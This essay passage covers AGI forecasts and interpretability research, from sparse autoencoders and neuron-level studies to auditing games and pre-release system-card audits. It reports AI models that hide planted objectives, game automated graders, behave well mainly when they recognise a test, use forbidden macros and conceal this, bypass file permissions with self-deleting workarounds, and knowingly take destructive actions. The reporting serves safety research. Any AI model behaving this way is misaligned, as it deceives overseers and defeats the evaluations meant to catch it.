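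Karpathy argues that present designs for AI agents are not close to general capability. Erdil disagrees with the short forecasts because, according to Epoch AI, he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards AGI, so he need not expect slower progress on them. Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, gives benchmarks more weight and had a median date of around 2031. More benchmark results of the same kind will not settle this dispute, because the two disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress.

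If AGI arrives by 2029, it will almost certainly come from deep learning, because no rival method has time to catch up. People who expect AGI that soon are therefore committed to the broad form, even if they don't say so. A forecast of 2050 is compatible with either answer, because it gives researchers more than two decades to find another method.

### Christiano in 2019 and 2026

In November 2026 Christiano warned an audience in Toronto of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. His warning didn't include a date for AGI, but an AI could hardly take over without outmanoeuvring the people trying to stop it, so he must think there is a substantial chance of very capable systems before the end of 2029.

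Christiano was much less worried in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failure to align AI would make the future about 10% worse in expectation, though he called this "kind of a random number" and said it would be higher if AI came soon. He thought a non-trivial alignment problem was about twice as likely to exist as not, and he was optimistic that interpretability and other methods could help solve it.

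The two statements measure different things. The 10% was a share of the future's value, with no deadline, and covered only AI that was not trying to do what its makers wanted. The 2026 warning concerns a takeover within three years. But in 2019 Christiano also described evidence that would change his mind, such as a model that behaved well only so that it could betray people later, or models exploiting things that simple human oversight misses. In Toronto he worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. This closely matches the second example, so his greater alarm seems to be at least partly a response to evidence he had said he would watch for.

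### Past forecasts and what happened

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and four had failed because the forecasters expected too much too soon. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

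Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from a wider group with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. This is compatible with the Ledger's record, because a prediction that comes true a year late still misses its deadline.

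The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey misjudged the order in which AI would reach milestones. They expected it to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI was solving famous open problems within three years. LEAP's date of 2050 may also be too late, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. But expert caution has sometimes been right. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1973 survey in which most respondents correctly predicted that human-level AI would take at least 50 years.

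Accurate short-term forecasts do not show whose date for AGI is right. Epoch AI examined 421 volunteers' predictions for 2025. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, but they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. The half of the volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later.

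Even the meaning of that 2030 date is unclear. Epoch AI describes the milestone as machines doing every task, apparently including physical ones, while AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as AI outperforming people at every cognitive task. These milestones could be years apart because physical tasks also depend on progress in robotics.

### Selection, money and shared evidence

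Survey respondents are not always the people who know most about the question. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in December 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that staff at leading AI companies were probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. In the 2023 round, 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Epoch AI's volunteers probably had the opposite bias, since most came through a newsletter and social media posts about AI forecasting, and three quarters gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

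Company leaders can see unreleased models, but they also have the most to gain from predicting that AGI will arrive soon. Fortune observes that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in a technology. That is sensible, but Todd's comparison suggests that company leaders have recently been less wrong than superforecasters, who have much less at stake. Sceptics can have a stake too. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, and some of the AAAI members who favour symbolic methods presumably work on them.

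Large numbers of respondents also provide less evidence than they seem to, because their errors are related. If the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ, and all are equally accurate, the average of *n* forecasts is only as reliable as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about all tasks. With a ρ of 0.1 they would be worth about ten independent forecasters, and with a ρ of 0.5 only two. Nobody can measure ρ for an event that has not happened, but it is probably well above zero. Epoch AI found many of its volunteers extending the same past growth rates, and most forecasters now know METR's time horizons. If those horizons fail to predict performance in ordinary jobs, many of the short forecasts will be wrong together.

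Someone who has already taken METR's trend into account should therefore give little extra weight to a forecast that only extends it. A forecaster can add more by judging whether success on well-defined technical tasks will carry over to the rest of human work, which is the question Erdil and Lifland disagree about.

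## Experiments on how well trained networks can be understood

If the shorter forecasts are right, interpretability researchers have about three years before AGI arrives. What they can achieve by then depends partly on how good their tools are now. For most of the past decade, their main obstacle was that single neurons seemed to represent several unrelated things. They built increasingly elaborate tools to get around this. In October 2026, one of the people who first described the problem argued that it was largely a misreading.

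### How a sparse autoencoder works

A very small network is enough to show superposition, the overlapping of more concepts than there are neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons but needs three concepts, and gives each concept its own pattern of activity:

dog = (1, 0)  car = (−0.5, 0.87)  tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron reacts to dogs, cars and trees, so researchers call it polysemantic. The two neurons together distinguish these concepts, but someone who watches only the first may conclude that it means nothing in particular.

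A sparse autoencoder for this network would have three units, one per concept. Each unit multiplies each of the two activities by the corresponding number in its pattern and adds the products. If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero.

| Input | Network's activity | Dog unit | Car unit | Tree unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A dog and a car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

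The autoencoder rebuilds the network's activity by multiplying each unit's output by that unit's pattern and adding the results. This gives back the original numbers for the car alone, but for the dog and the car together it gives (0.25, 0.43), the right mixture at half the strength. Overlapping patterns therefore work well only if few concepts occur together. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that represent five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple".

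In a real model nobody knows the patterns beforehand. Researchers record the model's activity on a large amount of text and train the autoencoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

Here *x* is the recorded activity, *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the *f*s are the outputs of its *m* units. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the units, and λ sets how heavily. The formula does not require that the model use a feature or that a person be able to understand it.

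There is good evidence that language models overlap some of what they store. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes measurements on open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. These models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions to represent them. All the tokens had representations, which overlapped slightly, and the overlap shrank as the models got wider, as the theory predicts. But the measurements cover only token representations and do not show that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts.

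### Gains and disappointments

In October 2023, Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Its researchers had scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. Features from a sparse autoencoder were far easier to interpret, and the next year the company extracted millions of them from one of its commercial models. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. This was progress because it showed that researchers could find a feature without knowing beforehand where to look, and then use it to change what a model did.

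The features still missed much of the model's activity. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activity at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq complained that most papers hid this by reporting the damage on a linear scale, where a small rise in loss looks harmless.

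The most influential disappointing result came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe at detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A linear probe computes the score *w·x + b* from the activity *x*, using weights *w* and a constant *b* learned from labelled examples. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that were missing from its training examples. Detectors that used only a few sparse-autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders also did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting concepts and steering models.

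These comparisons are slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for and having examples of it, whereas sparse autoencoders were attractive mainly because they might reveal a problem nobody had thought of. Still, if their features were the model's real concepts, a few should have been enough to recognise something as simple as a harmful request.

In another experiment, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random, so the models had learned nothing. By the usual automated scores, the features were often about as easy to describe as those from trained models. This may be because text itself contains overlapping structure that a random network largely preserves. If so, a feature for football might show only that passages about football share many words. Some features of trained models clearly came from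 learned computation, but the overall scores were not enough to identify them. A plausible name for a feature is therefore weak evidence that anyone has understood the model.

### The auditing game

One way around this problem is to plant a flaw in a network and test whether researchers can find it with interpretability tools. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an early version from 2019, when Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI. One researcher changes an image network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another then has to use the tools to work out what changed, without looking at the network's errors.

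In 2025 Anthropic ran a much more ambitious game, published as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The hidden goal was the one described earlier, exploiting the biases of automated scorers. To plant it, the researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases that such scorers supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to avoid revealing its goal when asked. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage, which is good evidence that it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

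Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the goal.

Interpretability contributed to this result, but it is hard to say how much. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to make the model misbehave, and searches of the training data. The data included the invented documents, so a team could use sparse-autoencoder features to form a rough suspicion and then look for the passage that confirmed it. The fourth team lacked both weights and data, so comparing it with the others shows that full access helps, but can't separate the value of looking inside the model from the value of reading its training data.

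The sample is also very small. Even if teams with full access succeeded only 37% of the time, all three would succeed in about one game in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one. Developers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a model on a narrow subject, which leaves strong traces. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on sequences of numbers, yet this made it express a love of cats. They subtracted the model's internal activity before the training from its activity afterwards and translated the difference into words. The top results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they amplified the difference, the model turned a request about coffee into one about cats.

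That method needs a copy of the model from before the flaw appeared. A natural flaw might develop gradually over months of training, along with the model's useful abilities, leaving no clean copy. Auditors in a game also know there is something to find, and the game's designers can recognise the right answer because they chose it. A natural flaw may not match any concept people already have a word for.

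Anthropic's game was harder than real life in one respect, because the researchers had trained the model not to reveal its goal. Many natural flaws would not be hidden this way. The dangerous exception is a model that has worked out for itself that it should hide something. Olah's early proposal excluded that case. He hoped audits would catch ordinary mistakes in what a model had learned, as long as the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

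### Tracing circuits

Anthropic's circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas and addition examples, is meant to show the steps a model takes from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. Researchers train a substitute, built from sparse features, for the model's layers of neurons. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature adds to the later ones, discard the features with little influence and draw the rest as a graph. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it on that model, as they did when they swapped Texas for California.

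Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from that quarter. Wherever the substitute fails to reproduce the real activity, the graph contains an error term, which affects the answer but is unexplained. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Olah, who now works at Anthropic, has worried that much of what networks contain may be "unobservable dark matter".

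A success rate of one in four is useful to a scientist, who can choose which prompts to study, but an auditor may have to explain why a model misbehaved on one particular prompt. The graph for that prompt may well be among the three quarters that explain little. The odds could be even worse, because unusual behaviour may depend on features too rare for the substitute to have learned.

OpenAI researchers have tried changing the model instead of the tools used to study it. They train small language models in which almost all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. One of these models learned to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using a procedure that a person can check in full by hand. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the network uses the first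 signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers, compares this work with a well-known circuit from 2022 that explained how a small model chooses the right name to finish a sentence. The earlier circuit involved more than two dozen attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels, and left the layers of neurons unexplained. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average value over ordinary text and check that the behaviour still occurs.

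This is impressive, but the models had to be built for the purpose. Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in them are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, and that the approach cannot scale to the most capable models. He hopes it will lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which researchers could study to learn how to interpret the next model.

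Gao also points out that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised. In one such test, researchers predict each feature's activity using only a written explanation of when it is active, replace the real activity with the predictions, and check whether the model works as well as before. A similar test applies to the connections in a circuit. Researchers therefore use weaker measures in order to see any progress, so a high score in an interpretability paper usually comes from one of the easier tests. Gao does not find the zero scores discouraging, because they leave plenty of room to improve, and he thinks the field should give more credit for rigour.

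*AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley. It shows that fully understanding even networks this small is far from routine. One of them, with 16 internal units and 432 weights, takes ten numbers in turn and outputs the position of the second largest, with about 95% accuracy. The center asks for an explanation good enough to estimate that accuracy from the weights, using less computation than running the network on many examples. Its researchers could explain a version with ten weights, but published the 432-weight network as an open challenge.

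The networks in *AlgZoo* may be harder to explain than their size suggests. With only 16 units, a network can't use a separate unit for each step of its method, whereas a large model might. The challenge therefore shows that size isn't the only difficulty, but it doesn't show that large models are impossible to understand.

### Cammarata's return to single neurons

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the most widely discussed result of the year. Cammarata had helped write the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons famous. He now argues that he and his colleagues misread their evidence, and that researchers can study neurons directly, without first untangling them with a second network.

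The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the old images again for a single feature they might share, and concluded that the neuron responds to V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. These extra cases matter because someone who had heard only "cats and cars" could not have predicted them. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata later revised the claim slightly, saying that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape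 is what they share.

The 2020 paper also contained a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah had taken this as a case of superposition, in which the dog neurons also stored the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron uses that combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata blames InceptionV1's architecture for much of what remains hard to interpret in the network. Researchers had been able to make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. When he retrained the network with later improvements to the design, but with the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger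 ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. Superposition predicts that networks short of space should pack unrelated things together, but the smaller ones did not.

Cammarata explains most of the other odd neurons by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron begins to respond to patterns related to the one it first detected, then to patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Mowshowitz quotes another example, a neuron in a leading language model that fired on "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they turned out to be "pr" words too.

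Cammarata used AI tools to help examine a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger and more recent open language model, counted poles, which are the strongly positive and strongly negative directions of a neuron's activity. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% had no explanation yet.

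Many reports compared these figures with 1.7%, the share of GPT-2 XL neurons that Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found interpretable in 2023. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since a sample of 500 has a margin of only about four percentage points. The two projects measured different things. In 2023, a neuron counted as interpretable only if a language model could write a description of it and use that description to predict closely how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The new test is whether the neuron has one main meaning, which is easier to pass. For example, a neuron may clearly be about ships even if nobody can predict how strongly it will respond to a given sentence.

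The 90% figure also comes from a different model than the old one, and counting poles separately makes a high score easier to reach. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and even those may have two jobs in total. The result also depends on how far the researchers look into weak responses. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He treats the percentages as a rough guide and warns against relying on a single score.

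### Tests and objections

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more strictly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activity on every token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect came from its strongest few per cent of responses. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers used these descriptions to predict its behaviour.

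Bushnaq's complaint about small changes in loss also applies here. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a 2.9% rise would take a model from Chinchilla's loss to the loss achievable with about a sixth of the compute. This conversion is rough because nobody fitted that law to the Qwen model, but the weak activity that the researchers discarded probably still contributes meaningfully to the model's performance.

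In the prediction experiments, a judge given a neuron's description could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Suppose the judge misses 5% of the passages that make the neuron fire and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and that the neuron fires on one passage in 1,000. Among a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag about 50,000. The description captures what the neuron mainly responds to, but it is far too imprecise to use alone for monitoring a model.

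In another test, which resembles Gao's strict measure, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's strong activity and replaced it, token by token, with what the description predicted. This undid 73% of the repairable damage. But Gao's measure would require replacing all the neurons together, and small errors in thousands of neurons could add up and break the model.

Other researchers have independently found support for the general claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse-autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons control a model's behaviour on one grammar task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In one Llama model, a single neuron responds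 to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The V-shape neuron answers this objection well because its description predicts new cases. "Do it yourself" is a weaker answer because its connection to "iy" lies in the neuron's history, so someone who knew only the first meaning would not have guessed the last. Tigges and colleagues themselves accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

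Nanda's other objection is more serious for safety. Researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. He imagines a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups, and modern models have far more. Cammarata replies, in effect, that each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a jigsaw puzzle. He therefore thinks that mapping the whole network may be easier than searching for "deception" in a mostly unexplained one. This is plausible for the parts of a network that often work together, but it helps less with a combination so rare that it never appears in the data researchers use to build the map.

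testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related point about data. Researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate surprising behaviour outside the situations in which a model was trained. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not hold there.

The gap between naming parts and understanding the whole also explains how experts could give such different numbers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. That estimate could be right even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Someone who knew the job title of nearly everyone at a large company would still not know how the company reached a particular decision.

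### Olah's conjecture

Cammarata's results are also relevant to Olah's 2019 conjecture about how interpretability changes as models become more capable. Olah conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. He expected concepts to become clearer as models approach human level, and to become alien, though still crisp, beyond it. If he is right, interpretability will become easier as it becomes more important, at least until AGI.

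The evidence for the rising part of the curve is mixed. Olah noticed that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and less capable image network. The rise from 70% in GPT-2 XL to 90% in Qwen3-32B also fits the conjecture, but one figure is a percentage of neurons and the other a percentage of poles. Cammarata also finds that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. However, the concepts in his small versions of the improved InceptionV1 were coarse but not muddled. This suggests that better architecture, not greater capacity, made some of the later networks easier to interpret.

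The best test across sizes so far comes from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which covers 23 open models. The researchers allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper, and measured how many neurons it had to keep active on each token. These are the results for the four families of ordinary models, which have no separate experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
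|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still grew about 20-fold. Individual neurons may be easier to interpret in a larger model, but explaining a whole answer requires accounting for many more of them. Olah's conjecture, which was about how clear a model's concepts are, may hold even as complete explanations become harder.

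Nobody has properly tested the falling part of the curve. Researchers should now be able to start, because the best models are already better than nearly everyone at mathematics but still worse than people at other things. One experiment could compare the neurons a model uses for new proofs with those it uses for everyday tasks. If the mathematical ones are hard to describe, models may develop Olah's alien concepts in some fields well before AGI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* suggests that the decline might not happen if AI systems help people interpret networks. Goodfire's agents already write descriptions of neurons, but someone would still have to check the descriptions of concepts that no person has.

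### How close the tools are to each standard

Interpretability already meets the lowest standard of maturity, which is to provide useful evidence. The auditing game is one example. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides a more practical one. It examined "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying individual neurons helped to show how. A developer who looked only at the model's lower test scores would have thought it safer than it was. Developers also use evidence from inside models in tests before release.

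Reliable diagnosis requires known rates of misses and false alarms across many models, and nobody has published those rates for naturally occurring flaws. The auditing game had only one model and four teams. A simple probe may come closest to this standard when developers can already name the problem and give examples of it. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found much the same for sparse autoencoders. Problems without examples are harder to diagnose, and the evidence on them comes mostly from planted flaws, which are probably easier to find than natural ones. Readable neurons could bring reliable diagnosis closer because researchers could look for flaws without first training a second network, which loses part of the model's behaviour.

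A near-guarantee would require researchers to explain almost everything a network can do. When *AlgZoo* appeared, they had not managed this for a network with 432 weights, and a leading model has many billions. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, researchers would still need to explain Nanda's rare combinations, which is where a hidden trigger would be.

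## Interpretability in the safety testing of released models

Unlike the designers of an auditing game, a developer preparing to release a model does not know whether anything is wrong with it. Developers describe their checks for problems in a system card, a long document they publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes an audit of the model's internal activity, which the company believed was the first such audit of a leading language model before release.

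### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong for its own benefit. In one, it played a company's AI assistant that had been leaking trade techniques to students and could delete the evidence because of a gap in the company's logging. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any scenario, whereas its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote in more than 80% of the scenarios that it seemed to be facing a test.

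The researchers therefore needed to know whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding transcripts that mentioned a test would not have settled this. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with a version from early in the last phase of training. On several sets of test scenarios, features for fake or suspicious content were among those that had strengthened most.

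They then weakened this recognition and watched what the model did. They chose 14 patterns of internal activity that seemed related to it. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, and four came from pairs of contrasting sentences. For example, they took the model's activity after reading "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted its activity after the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". If *v* is such a pattern and *x* is the model's activity at one token, the intervention replaces *x* with

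x′ = x − αv

where α sets the strength. The researchers did this at every token, with one pattern at a time.

Weakening any of the 14 patterns made the model mention tests much less often. The most effective interventions raised misbehaviour from zero to 8–9%, while most of the others raised it to 1–5% or left it at zero. In the scenario about the leaked techniques, the altered model carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The unaltered model had refused without mentioning a test, which suggests that it had recognised the test without saying so and that this contributed to its refusal.

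Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also weakened ten features chosen at random. None of these changes caused misbehaviour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that part of the model's good behaviour depended on internal patterns related to being tested.

The 8% figure comes from extreme scenarios that closely resembled ones from the model's training, so it does not show how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. It is also the highest of 14 results. Eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, so the experiment can't show whether the altered model was really better than Sonnet 4.

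The true effect of recognising tests could be larger than the experiment suggests, because the interventions may have left some recognition in place. It could also be smaller, because a pattern that distinguishes tests from real situations might also represent something about ethics, and removing it would then weaken the model's ethics as well as its recognition of tests. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely but cannot rule it out. The random features don't help rule it out, since most of them presumably have nothing to do with ethics. The altered model also deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual, so the intervention may have made it reason less well.

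The effect varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the same interventions led to only one or a few cases of misbehaviour, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Recognising tests therefore explains only part of the improvement over Sonnet 4. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, came to a similar view from behaviour alone, because the model had also improved in situations that could easily occur in real use and gave no sign of being tests.

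Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. This would be less sinister than deliberate deception, but tests would still make the model look safer than it is.

### Internal analysis in the 2026 system cards

By April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview included a substantial section on internal analysis. During training, an automated system sampled transcripts and looked for features related to deception, distress, test recognition and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), according to hugobowne's summary (*Section 4b*). Researchers also examined the model's internal activity when it did something it had no permission to do. They regularly found active features for rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation,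 even when the written reasoning showed no sign of them (hugobowne, *Section 4a*). Anthropic found no coherent set of misaligned goals.

TechRadar's *Quand une IA apprend à tricher sans le dire* describes two of the cases. In one, the instructions forbade macros, but the model used them anyway and added a variable implying that it had not. In the other, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it built a workaround that deleted itself afterwards. The stated reason was to keep the record of changes tidy. An Anthropic researcher called this plausible, but features related to concealment were active, which gave investigators a reason to doubt an explanation they might otherwise have accepted. This activity doesn't prove intent, because a feature that researchers have labelled "concealment" might also respond to harmless tidying. The most troubling examples came from early versions,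 and Anthropic had largely fixed these problems before the limited release.

Anthropic's card for a later model, Mythos 5, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal analysis indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This finding matters because clearer instructions may be enough for a model that misunderstands a rule, but will do little for one that understands the rule and breaks it anyway.

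For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic measured how often recognition of a test affected what the model did. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the company's behavioural audits, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected recognition of the test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the results:

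| Model | Transcripts in which recognising a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious omission. A model that refuses a harmful request because it has recognised a test might comply in real use, whereas one that merely adds a remark about the test might act the same way in both settings. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, for all its faults, did estimate the size of the effect.

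Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* also presents a method for describing a model's internal activity in words. One network translates the activity into text, and a second network tries to rebuild the activity from that text alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, and the descriptions become more informative during training. These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features. But training rewards text that helps the second network rebuild the activity, whether or not the text is true, so researchers still need to check fluent descriptions by experiment.

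For their 2025 releases, OpenAI and Google DeepMind relied mainly on evidence from models' behaviour and written reasoning rather than their internal activity. OpenAI reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% for o3. Google DeepMind tested whether its Gemini models could act stealthily or work out facts about their own situation. Both companies may have examined more than they published. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's cards with those of OpenAI and Google, but only on how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not on how the models behave.

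### Why behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it was

Suppose a model passes 100 independent tests without misbehaving. If it recognised none of them, its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is probably below 3% (with 95% confidence). But if it always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other tests count as evidence. If it recognised *k* of the 100, the upper limit becomes

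1 − 0.05^(1/(100 − k))

If the model recognises 50 of the tests, the limit is about 6%, and if it recognises 90, the limit is 26%. The tester sees the same perfect score in all three cases. In practice the limits would be even less reliable, because the tests the model doesn't recognise are not a random sample.

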